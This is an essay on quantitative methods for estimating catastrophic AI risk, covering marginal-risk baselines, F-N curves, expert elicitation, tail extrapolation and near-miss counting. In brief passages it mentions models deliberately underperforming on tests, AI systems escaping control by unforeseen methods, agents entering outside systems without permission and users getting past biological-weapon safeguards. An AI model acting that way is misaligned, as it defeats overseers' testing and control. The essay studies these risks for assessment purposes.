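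There is a good case for using marginal risk, because a developer controls only its own model and marginal risk is the change in risk from releasing it. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call the approach generally sensible and point out that a difference in risk is easier to measure than the absolute risk of a rare event. Koessler and colleagues also prefer it where AI worsens an existing risk, provided the increase is measured in absolute terms. They note that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed historical standard could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

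But suppose every developer in the example treats a margin below 0.00005 a year as negligible. All ten release their models, and the risk triples without anyone breaking the rule. If they do the same each year for five years, the frequency reaches 0.0022 a year, eleven times what it was without AI. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the absolute risk rises across the industry and nobody detects it. It happens because the baseline moves. If the developers had measured from the world without AI, the second model would have shown an increase of 0.00008 a year and failed the test.

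*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. It recommends that developers name their baseline and prepare to reduce aggregate risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Two companies can therefore report the same marginal risk but measure it against different baselines. In mid-2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta asked whether a model enabled an outcome that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not.

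In the example, the ten models' marginal risks add up to AI's total contribution, but they don't always. Suppose instead that any one of the ten models gives attackers all the help they can use. The first release then adds 0.0004 attacks a year, and the other nine add none. Once all ten are available, withdrawing any one of them would not reduce the frequency of attacks. Every developer can therefore correctly claim a marginal risk of zero, even though AI has tripled that frequency.

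In a discussion under the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, one participant argued that, with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk each one adds should naively be only three to ten times smaller than the total risk. A reply gave the example of three developers, each independently 80 per cent likely to cause the harm. The chance that at least one causes it is 99.2 per cent, and without one of them it would still be 96 per cent. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

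Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. No single mine could have prevented the illness by protecting him, but in some jurisdictions a court would hold each mine liable. Checking only whether the harm would have happened without a given contributor fails when the other contributors are enough to cause it.

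Williams and colleagues are most critical of using a competitor's model as the baseline. As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this baseline, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI, for example, allowed itself to relax safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones, but only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the other developer.

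Those conditions would answer much of the objection if OpenAI could verify them, but Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge each other's models and safeguards well enough. Even with perfect information, the risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the more dangerous model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. New York's law also rules out part of this reasoning. It excludes harm from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, such as in a textbook, but not if the only other source is a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), such as the one behind a rival's chatbot.

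A limit on AI as a whole should be compared with the difference in risk between the world with AI and the world without it. The risk added by a single developer helps with a decision about one release, but it can be compared only with that developer's share of the limit. The difference doesn't always form a valid F-N curve. Suppose AI leaves the frequency of an attack at 0.001 a year but raises its toll from 100 deaths to 1,000. AI then adds nothing to the frequency of attacks that kill at least 100 people, but adds 0.001 a year to the frequency of those that kill at least 1,000. The difference therefore rises with N, the number of deaths, which an F-N curve can never do. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, the difference is negative, which a logarithmic axis can't show. Analysts can avoid both problems by drawing the curves with and without AI on the same plot.

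Analysts need a baseline to draw the curve without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step of a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies. This becomes harder with time because recent attackers have had chatbots, so records of their attacks no longer describe a world without AI. Loss of control has no such baseline because it can't happen without AI, so its whole frequency is attributed to AI. Dividing that frequency among developers is still difficult. Williams and colleagues note that if one risky model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of control, a second could double the probability, and that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous.

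## Estimating the frequency of events that have never happened

Analysts can estimate the frequency of an AI catastrophe in much the same way as that of a gas cloud over a housing estate, by dividing the event into parts and estimating each part separately. First they split a pathway, such as cyber misuse, into scenarios, each of which is one chain of events from a first step to the harm. For each scenario they estimate how many people or groups might attempt it, how often each would try, and how likely an attempt is to get through every step. Multiplying these gives the frequency of success. The analysts then need a distribution of harm, which gives the chance that a successful attempt kills at least N people:

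F(N) = actors × attempts per actor per year × P(every step succeeds) × P(N or more deaths, given success).

In an invented scenario, criminals try to shut down a city's electricity grid in winter. Twenty groups each try once every two years on average, which makes 10 attempts a year. An attempt has a 20 per cent chance of getting into the grid operator's office network. From there it has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the control systems, and then a 5 per cent chance of causing a blackout that lasts for days. The chance of getting through all three steps is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, so 10 attempts a year cause an average of 0.01 such blackouts a year. If one in ten of these blackouts kills 100 or more people, F(100) is 0.001 a year, which is one point on the F-N plot. If one in a hundred kills 1,000 or more, F(1,000) is 0.0001 a year.

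Those are the frequencies without AI. Suppose that a new model raises the number of interested groups to 30, doubles the number of attempts each group makes, doubles the chance of the first step and raises the chance of the second to 15 per cent. No single figure more than doubles, but together the changes multiply F(100) by 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 9, raising it to 0.009 a year. Errors also multiply, so an analyst who overestimates all six numbers behind F(100) by a factor of two gets a result 64 times too high.

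### Six steps from scenarios to a risk estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by a team at SaferAI, turns this arithmetic into a six-step procedure. The team developed it for cyberattacks and measures harm in dollars, but believes it also suits biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Analysts begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their lists of these elements allow 560 combinations. They discard implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and favour those with many precedents. They also look for scenarios in which AI would make a large difference by improving attacks, making them more numerous or making new ones possible.

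The second step is to break each scenario into parameters: the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the steps of the attack and the damage. Analysts split each step until an expert could estimate every piece. They can also split too far. An expert who judges whether a state could break into a network draws on all they know about past break-ins, whereas a model that lists particular techniques leaves out any that the analysts forgot. Some steps have alternative routes. If attackers can try two routes independently, and one works 30 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44 per cent.

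Third, the analysts estimate the baseline, and an expert in the field reviews the figures. SaferAI tested this review by replacing three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario with false ones and rewriting the reasons to match. The reviewer objected to all three, and his comments were closer to the original figures than to the false ones. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there was only one reviewer and he knew that some figures might be false. When the team raised one probability from 50 to 85 per cent, he called it only "probably a little high" and suggested 60. The published log includes his comments on just the three altered figures, so we can't tell whether he also objected to genuine ones. The team didn't know the true values either, so the test shows at most that the reviewer and the team had similar beliefs.

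The fourth step is to choose evidence of what an AI model can do. SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and work for many models. Studies that compare people's performance with and without AI are more informative, but they are expensive and soon out of date. Benchmarks also go out of date, because they no longer distinguish between the best models once those models score close to the maximum. Analysts then have to find a harder benchmark and repeat the fifth step.

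In that fifth step, experts estimate the uplift, meaning how much AI changes each parameter. They consider about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagine a model that can reliably solve it but nothing harder, and estimate the chance that an attacker with full access to that model would succeed at a given step of the attack. Analysts then interpolate between these estimates to get an estimate for any new model from its benchmark results.

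The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each parameter from the range an expert considered plausible, calculates the risk, and repeats the process many times.

### Where the numbers come from

SaferAI collects the experts' estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the scenario alone and gives a figure and a written reason for every parameter. The organisers then show the group where its members disagree most, and the experts discuss why. Afterwards each expert gives a second estimate, but they don't have to reach agreement or change their minds. The organisers combine these second estimates.

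For every figure, the experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. This format guards against overconfidence. An expert who answers 5, 40, 15 and 80 per cent has accepted a one in five chance that the true value lies outside the range from 5 to 40 per cent. Analysts fit a probability distribution to the answers.

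A scenario can have tens of parameters, each estimated for about five levels of AI ability, and experts may need up to a month of part-time work to complete one scenario. The team saves some effort by not estimating the uplift for steps that already succeed more than 85 per cent of the time. But the experts have to understand both AI and the field in question, and the team expects few people to know both AI and biology.

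SaferAI therefore also tried using a language model to make the estimates. The model plays five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and the team averages their answers. The team also tells the model that it has been overconfident in the past. In tests, its estimates of uplift rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task, and its estimates of success responded sensibly to stronger attackers and defences. The human experts were split into two groups, and the model's reasoning and the trend of its estimates closely matched those of one group. When the team gave it two benchmarks for similar skills, its estimates of uplift differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

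These results show that the model is consistent, but not that it is accurate. A model that put every probability ten times too low could pass most of the same tests. A close match with one of two human groups is weak evidence of accuracy when nobody knows which group was right. The five invented experts also share the blind spots of the single model that plays them, and averaging their answers won't remove those. On one full scenario, the model's estimate of the expected harm differed from the human experts' estimate. The model rated it much less likely that attackers would benefit from an AI system that could solve all of Cybench, a benchmark of hacking-competition puzzles. The comparison doesn't show whether this reflects good judgement or a bias.

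### From a simulation to an exceedance curve

Each run of SaferAI's simulation uses one value for each parameter and produces one estimate of the expected damage per year. The distribution of estimates across thousands of runs shows how unsure the experts are about the average. This distribution is not an exceedance curve. Suppose all the experts are certain that an attack with 1,000 deaths happens once in 1,000 years on average. Every run then gives an expected loss of one death a year, so the distribution is a single spike at one. A reader couldn't tell from it that 1,000 people could die in one attack, but could see this on an F-N curve, where F(1,000) would be 0.001.

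The paper's abstract gives "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages" as an example of a result, but the simulation supports only statements about expected annual damage. Even a distribution of annual damage would not be an F-N curve, because an annual total doesn't distinguish one large attack from many small ones.

To draw the curve, analysts need a second simulation inside the first. For each set of parameter values, the computer simulates, say, 100,000 years of attacks and draws a death toll for each successful one. It sorts the tolls from largest to smallest and divides each toll's rank by 100,000 to get the yearly frequency of events at least that deadly. In the invented grid scenario with AI, 100,000 years contain about 9,000 blackouts, of which about 900 kill 100 or more people, so F(100) is 900 / 100,000 = 0.009 a year, as before. Each set of parameter values gives one curve.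 The average of these curves at each N is the analysts' single best curve, and their spread is the uncertainty band around it.

SaferAI lists a two-level simulation as a possible extension but left it out to keep the model simple. It would also require more from the experts, who now estimate the average damage of a successful attack and would instead have to estimate the probability of each size of damage. SaferAI says its method probably underestimates the total risk when very large events make up much of it, and recommends modelling those events separately. The correction may be modest for dollar losses from ordinary cybercrime, but it matters more for a curve of mass deaths, which consists almost entirely of very large events.

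### Bands instead of a curve

SaferAI's method needs so much detail that it can cover only a few scenarios. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt a method from nuclear power and aerospace to cover more scenarios in less detail. They accept a mediocre answer as long as it addresses the right question. They don't think anyone can estimate a precise probability for an unprecedented event, so assessors choose a band for its likelihood and another for its severity, each as coarse as an order of magnitude.

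Their formula for likelihood is also simpler. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, assessors multiply the chance that a capability exists by the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. They then combine the two bands in the ten-level matrix mentioned earlier.

A frequency band and a severity band together form a box on an F-N plot. Suppose that assessors expect a scenario to occur between once in 100,000 years and once in 10,000 years, and to kill between 100 and 1,000 people. HSE's limit line, 0.01/N, allows 0.0001 a year at 100 deaths and 0.00001 a year at 1,000 deaths, so it runs from the top left corner of the box to the bottom right. The scenario could therefore be anywhere from a tenth of the limit to ten times the limit. These bands may accurately reflect what the assessors know, but they can't show whether the risk is tolerable.

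Bands are also awkward to add up. Ten scenarios in the same likelihood band have a combined frequency one band higher, so the total can be serious even when every scenario on the list looks minor. Assessors can avoid missing this by adding the numerical limits of the bands, which also lets them draw upper and lower stepped frequency-severity curves. They can't draw these curves once they have reduced each scenario to one of ten risk levels, because the level alone doesn't show how much of it comes from frequency and how much from severity.

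Assigning a scenario to a frequency band takes far less time than estimating a specific number, and people who would never agree on 3 in 100,000 might agree on a band. This matters when assessors would otherwise leave the scenario out, which amounts to giving it a frequency of zero. For an event that nobody has observed, using bands probably loses no real precision. Bands seem better for deciding which scenarios deserve a detailed model, but comparing scenarios with a criterion line requires numbers.

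### Dark speculation

Both methods start from a list of things that could go wrong. In many other fields, this list is well known. Drug regulators, for example, know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often a new drug causes it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that the central problem with frontier AI is making the list. Analysts can't assign probabilities to events they have never thought of. They are also prone to what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

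Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into unimagined, imagined and observed events. An unimagined event becomes imagined when someone describes it, and an imagined event becomes observed if it happens. The researchers assume that people record what they imagine and never forget it, so events never move back to an earlier category.

To calculate the losses, they use a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance. Events of a given type arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. Each causes a loss Z, which is independent of the other losses and comes from the same distribution. If K events have happened after t years, the total loss is

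X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_K.

The F-N curve follows directly from this model. If losses are deaths, a share P(Z ≥ N) of the events kill N or more people, so

F(N) = λ × P(Z ≥ N).

The expected loss per year is λξ, where ξ is the average loss per event. Carpenter and colleagues focus on this expected loss and its variance rather than the whole curve. Their full model also includes small, gradual losses, but they deliberately leave these out of their procedure.

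The procedure is a repeated exchange between two groups. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe. A community of underwriters, who are used to pricing risks, then estimates how often the event would occur and how much harm it would do. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have happened. The agency combines the figures into what the paper calls a process-knowable risk estimate, publishes it and writes another story.

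American terrorism insurance provides a precedent for estimating losses from a hypothetical event. The Treasury describes an attack in detail, and insurers estimate what they would lose. But the insurers don't have to estimate how likely the attack is, which is the harder part of the task for AI catastrophes.

Carpenter and colleagues compare their estimate with that of an analyst who doesn't speculate. This analyst sees every observed event but notices an imagined risk only with probability π. For each imagined risk, the resulting estimate of expected loss is too low by

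(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the underwriters expect a certain catastrophe once in 1,000 years and 2,000 deaths when it happens. This adds two deaths a year to their estimate. If π is 0.25, the unspeculative analyst adds only half a death a year on average. The analyst's estimate of the variance is too low in the same proportion, so the losses look smaller and steadier to the analyst than to the underwriters. If unspeculative analysts get better at noticing risks over time, speculation is most useful in the early rounds.

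The result is less impressive than it looks because it measures error against the speculators' own estimate, not the true risk. An analyst who leaves out part of a positive total will always get a lower figure than one who includes all of it. The model allows for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assumes that they average zero. If the underwriters instead put the frequency of the catastrophe ten times too high, the true expected loss is 0.2 deaths a year. The speculative estimate of 2 is then wrong by 1.8, and the naive estimate of 0.5 is wrong by only 0.3.

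Carpenter and colleagues warn that a frightening story could inflate the estimated risk until a regulator banned or delayed a technology without good reason. They propose keeping the people who write the stories apart from the underwriters who judge them, so that the underwriters can read a vivid story sceptically and give it a frequency close to zero. In their model, however, this helps because they assume that the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined catastrophe grows. The opposite seems at least as likely, since underwriters have the least experience with the largest losses. Separating the roles is still sensible, if only because a writer who has spent weeks making a catastrophe plausible is badly placed to judge its odds. SaferAI separates them only in part. Its own team writes the scenarios and drafts the baseline figures, and outside experts then review them.

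### What the list leaves out

Even if every estimate on a list is right and no scenario appears twice, the total is only a lower bound, because any missing scenario would add to it. Omissions can also make the curve too steep, because the largest catastrophes have the fewest precedents and analysts may miss more of the risk from them. Suppose the true F(100) is 0.001 a year and the true F(10,000) is 0.00001, which gives a slope of −1. If analysts find half of the risk at 100 deaths but only a tenth of it at 10,000, they will draw a curve with F(100) = 0.0005 and F(10,000) = 0.000001, which has a slope of about −1.35.

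SaferAI acknowledges that it favours scenarios with precedents and might miss, for example, an AI agent attacking a new kind of target with a new kind of weapon. Models of this type can include a "leak" term for causes that aren't listed, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity. It argues that novel scenarios are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for financial losses, most of which come from familiar crimes, but not for mass deaths from AI, for which every scenario is novel.

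The team doesn't claim to measure total risk. It suggests treating each scenario as representative of a wider category and adjusting a general risk threshold to fit. Analysts would then have to make another guess, about what share of the category's risk each scenario accounts for.

Wisakanto and colleagues agree that nobody can list every way in which AI could cause harm, so they try to sample the possibilities systematically, using a taxonomy of what a system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and what it could damage. Assessors go through the items one at a time, asking what would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level. They consider harm from systems that perform a task too well and from systems that fail. They also work forwards from an ability to its possible effects and backwards from a disaster to its possible causes. If a disaster turns up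 only in the backward search, the forward list has a gap. This is a useful check, but it can't find disasters that both searches miss or estimate how many there are.

Carpenter and colleagues recommend using teams with different backgrounds and auditing how they produce their stories. They argue that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it adds new scenarios. This is true only if the underwriters' estimates are reasonably good. They also accept that some events will remain unimagined. They recommend adding stories as long as the gain in accuracy and any ideas for prevention justify the cost of producing another, which could continue indefinitely if AI keeps creating new kinds of risk.

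A longer list may change the risk. Malicious people could learn from published stories, and an AI system trying to escape control might choose a method its overseers hadn't imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories secret, although this makes them harder for others to check or improve.

### Steps that share a cause

Analysts can multiply the chances of several steps if each one is the chance of success given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying the average success rates instead gives the wrong answer if success at each step depends on a common factor, such as the attacker's skill. Suppose that an attack has four steps. Half of the groups attempting it are skilled and succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time, and the rest succeed 10 per cent of the time. The average for each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying four of those gives 6 per cent.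 But the skilled groups complete all four steps 66 per cent of the time and the others almost never do, so the true average is 33 per cent, more than five times as high.

SaferAI avoids much of this problem by specifying the type of attacker and asking for the chance of each step given success so far. Its model still treats the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, although an attack that usually works should attract more people. Assuming independence can also exaggerate the risk. Two alternative routes that each work 30 per cent of the time give a 51 per cent chance of success if they are independent, but only 30 per cent if they succeed or fail together because they rely on the same weakness in the defences.

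The most important common cause may be flawed testing of the AI model. If testers don't bring out everything the model can do, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on the results will be too low. The SaferAI team expects that the probability of such a failure would matter more than any other parameter if analysts included it, but the team's current risk model treats the test results as accurate.

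Whole catastrophes can be linked as well. Carpenter and colleagues assume that events occur independently, but recognise that a newly discovered weakness could set off a series of attacks and that a power grid failure could spread to other systems. They say that analysts can add such links to the model and that speculation improves the estimates either way. The second point is fair, but an underwriter who prices one story at a time will miss the links unless somebody writes a story about them.

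### Judgements that nobody can score

A catastrophe forecaster's record is almost impossible to check. Suppose one expert estimates that an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people happens once in 1,000 years, and another estimates once in 10,000 years. The first estimate implies a 98 per cent chance of 20 years without such an attack, and the second implies 99.8 per cent. Twenty years without an attack would therefore barely favour one estimate over the other, although they differ by a factor of ten, and the AI systems the experts were judging would be long out of use by then.

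A structured discussion between experts can expose misunderstandings and careless reasoning, but it doesn't solve this, because the experts may share a mistake. SaferAI says its own comparisons between independent estimates have the same limitation, since both estimates could be wrong. It proposes testing the parts of a model instead. Its researchers want to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people with cyber tasks, and to compare other predictions with security companies' records. One of their models predicts a visible rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI reaches a certain level. They warn that the causes will be hard to separate, because AI abilities and attacks are changing at the same time.

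This is the best answer to the objection. It is also a reason to prefer numbers to words, because a forecast that attacks will become ten times as damaging can be proved wrong much more easily than a forecast of "significantly" more damage. But the tests work best for steps that happen often, such as break-ins and ransom demands. For a catastrophe with thousands of deaths, estimates of the final steps and the distribution of harm have to come from other sources, and these estimates determine the right-hand end of the curve.

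## Using smaller events and near misses to anchor the tail

An empty record is weak evidence about how often AI catastrophes happen, but it does rule something out. If they happened F times a year on average, the chance of seeing none in T years would be exp(−F × T). By convention, statisticians reject any frequency that would have made the empty record less than 5 per cent likely. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, the highest frequency they can't reject is

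F = 3 / T.

Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only frequencies above 1 a year. HSE's limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths is 1 in 5,000 a year, and showing in this way that the frequency is below that limit would take 15,000 years without such an accident. The bound is the same for every death toll that has never occurred, so on an F-N plot it is a horizontal line, and the true frequency could be anywhere below it. After three years, the line is at 5,000 times HSE's limit for 50 deaths and 100,000 times its limit for 1,000 deaths.

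Industrial analysts can shorten the wait by pooling similar sites, because 1,000 sites provide 15,000 site-years of experience in 15 years. Pooling AI models doesn't help in the same way. A hundred models observed for three years provide 300 model-years, which lowers the bound for each model to 1 in 100 a year but leaves the bound for all of them together at 1 a year.

The formula also assumes that the frequency stays constant. If it doubles every year as models improve, three years without a catastrophe give a bound of 3.4 catastrophes for the fourth year, compared with 1 a year from the simple formula. A longer record would hardly lower this bound. The expected number of catastrophes next year would always exceed the total for all past years, so the bound would stay above 3.

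### Extending the curve from smaller events

Smaller events are more common, so analysts can count them and extend the curve to larger ones. The simplest way is to assume a power law above some cut-off m:

F(N) = F(m) × (m / N)^a.

Like a criterion line, this line is straight on an F-N plot, and a smaller tail exponent, a, makes it less steep. When a is below 1, most of the expected deaths come from the very largest events.

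Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-related events with 10 or more deaths happen once every ten years. A million deaths is 100,000 times that cut-off, so the formula divides 0.1 per year by 100,000 to the power of a to get the frequency of events with a million or more deaths.

| Tail exponent a | Events with 1,000 or more deaths | Events with 1 million or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 in 400 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
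| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| 1.2 | 1 in 2,500 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1.4 | 1 in 6,300 a year | 1 in 100 million a year |

Each change of 0.2 in the exponent changes the last column by a factor of ten, and small samples don't determine the exponent nearly that well. The estimate's standard error is roughly a/√n, where n is the number of events above the cut-off. With 25 events and an estimate of 1.0, the standard error is 0.2 and the 95 per cent range is about 0.6 to 1.4. The frequency of events with a million deaths could then be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million a year, even if the power law is exactly right.

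Statisticians often prefer the generalised Pareto distribution, which is more flexible. Extreme value theory shows that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high enough cut-off u approximately follow it. The curve is

F(N) = F(u) × (1 + ξ(N − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, the curve approaches a power law with exponent 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the frequency falls exponentially, and if ξ is negative, there is a largest possible event. The extra flexibility doesn't make extrapolation safer. Take u = 10 and σ = 10. At 100 deaths, the curve for ξ = 1 is only three times as high as the curve for ξ = 0.5, a gap that a small sample could easily miss. At a million deaths it is 25,000 times as high.

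### What terrorism data can support

Terrorism is a useful test because it has a long record of small events and one very large one. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated how likely an attack as deadly as the one on New York on 11 September 2001 was, given all the other attacks. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. The New York attack killed 2,749 people, and the next largest, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500.

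They removed the New York attack from the data so that it couldn't influence the estimate. Then they randomly drew attacks from the remaining list, with replacement, until the sample was as long as the list. They fitted a curve to the sampled attacks with at least 10 deaths and calculated the chance that at least one attack in the whole period would kill 2,749 or more people. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the spread of the results to get an interval for that chance.

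The fitted power law has an exponent of 2.4 for the probability of each exact toll, which corresponds to a = 1.4 for the exceedance curve. Under this fit, each deadly attack has a 1 in 37,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. Multiplying by 13,274 attacks gives 0.36 expected attacks at least that large in 40 years, so the probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.36), or 30 per cent.

Other curves fitted the data about equally well, so Clauset and Woodard reported results for each. The last column converts their probabilities into average annual frequencies.

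| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval | Implied frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, cut-off fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% | once in 113 years |
| Power law, cut-off also estimated | 35% | 18–67% | once in 94 years |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% | once in 193 years |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% | once in 337 years |

Extrapolation works fairly well here. The four estimates differ by less than a factor of four, and none of them makes the New York attack extremely improbable. Clauset and Woodard got a similar result when they used only attacks from before 2001. A forecaster in 2000 who treated an attack with thousands of deaths as practically impossible would have been ignoring the evidence from smaller attacks.

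Forecasts are much less certain, because they also depend on how many attacks there will be. For 2012 to 2021, the estimated chance of another attack of this size ranged from 4 per cent, with the log-normal curve and 400 deadly attacks a year, to 94 per cent, with the power law and 10,000 a year. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, objected to predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard agree that terrorism won't stay the same over long periods. But in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), they point out that the worldwide distribution of death tolls is regular, even though individual attacks depend heavily on circumstance. They think this suggests that less severe attacks can provide accurate estimates for large ones.

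That may be true when the large event is five or six times the size of the next largest, but a million deaths is 2,000 times the toll in Sinjar. Extending the power law that far gives a frequency of about 1 in 430,000 a year. Clauset and Woodard also fitted a curve to international attacks alone, in which the attacker and the target come from different countries, and found an exceedance exponent of only 0.93. Extending that curve gives about 1 in 15,000 a year. International attacks would then be 29 times as frequent at a million deaths as all attacks, even though they are a small part of the full list. That is impossible, so at least one of the curves must be badly wrong at that size.

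Another reason to stop extrapolating well short of a million deaths is that an attack that large would almost certainly need a weapon that hardly appears in the data. Explosives contributed most to the estimated risk of an attack on the scale of New York, followed by fire and firearms. Chemical and biological attacks can be very large, but they have been rare at every size, so they contributed little.

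### Counting near misses

Precursor analysis doesn't require a smooth curve from small events to large ones. A precursor is an observed event that went part of the way towards a disaster. Analysts estimate the probability that each one would have gone the rest of the way, add up these probabilities and divide by the length of the record:

F = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / T.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since 1979. A review committee had recommended in 1978 that the NRC learn more from operating experience, and the accident at Three Mile Island made this more urgent. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim has always been to measure the risk from all US plants together rather than from any single plant.

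The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Plant operators must report certain failures and shutdowns, and a contractor screens out the reports that meet none of the criteria for a possible precursor. For the rest, analysts use a computer model of the plant. If the plant lost its outside power supply, for example, they calculate the probability that enough other equipment would also have failed for the reactor core to be damaged. If a backup generator was broken but nothing else happened, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while it was out of action. In general, an event counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

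The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission received 165 reports in 2024. It screened out 141, analysed the other 24 and identified nine of them as precursors, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding. One of the ten was a loss of outside power at a reactor in Texas. The reactor shut down automatically and the emergency generators started, and analysts put the chance of core damage at 4 in a million.

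The NRC counted 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, a decade when no US reactor core melted. Two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. An unweighted count would have been misleading, because the total risk depends mostly on the probabilities assigned to the worst few precursors.

An example with invented numbers shows how to apply the same arithmetic to AI. Suppose a regulator collects reports for a year and finds three kinds of precursor to an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

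| Invented precursor | Number in the year | Chance that each would have led to 1,000 or more deaths | Contribution to F(1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent under test enters an outside computer system without permission | 40 | 1 in 1 million | 0.00004 |
| A user with violent aims gets past a model's safeguards on biological weapons | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00005 |
| Criminals using AI gain control of a city's water treatment before staff notice | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |

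The total is 0.00109 a year, or about one such event in 900 years. This is much more informative than the bound of 1 a year from the empty record, but 92 per cent of it comes from the water treatment case. The total would have been 0.01 if the analysts had put the chance of disaster there at 1 in 100, or 0.0001 at 1 in 100,000. To draw a curve, they would also need a separate probability for each death toll, since an intrusion that could plausibly kill 1,000 people might have no realistic chance of killing a million.

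The NRC calculates its probabilities from models in which engineers have listed the remaining safety systems and know roughly how often each one fails. No comparable model exists for the water treatment case, let alone for cases where a user asks about biological weapons.

### What the AI record contains

The record of AI incidents is growing quickly, but almost all of it concerns small harms. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) combined public incident databases, AI companies' disclosures about misuse, and lawsuits into one index of incidents, and built a second index of frontier AI use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350 per cent a year, so the number of incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the two years.

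Trout and colleagues treat this as good news for insurers, who can charge by the amount of use. But an F-N curve shows events per year, and annual incidents quadrupled in two years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and that the index combines very different problems. Greater public attention could also raise the number of reported incidents without any change in what AI systems do.

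The same report describes signs that the tail of losses is thickening. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline had to honour. In 2025 a solar company in Minnesota sued Google, alleging that false statements in its AI search results had cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful death cases against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues expect that some could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

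These cases suggest that the largest losses are rising, but they can't be used to estimate the tail exponent. The largest loss on record tends to rise with the number of incidents even if the distribution stays the same. With an exponent of 1, four times as many incidents make the largest loss about four times as big. The jump from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is far more than fourfold, but the authors picked these cases as illustrations, and several are claims that no court has decided. Estimating an exponent requires the size of every loss above a cut-off, and nobody has published such a list. The lead author and several co-authors work for a company that insures AI risks, so they have an interest in persuading other firms that the risks are large but manageable.

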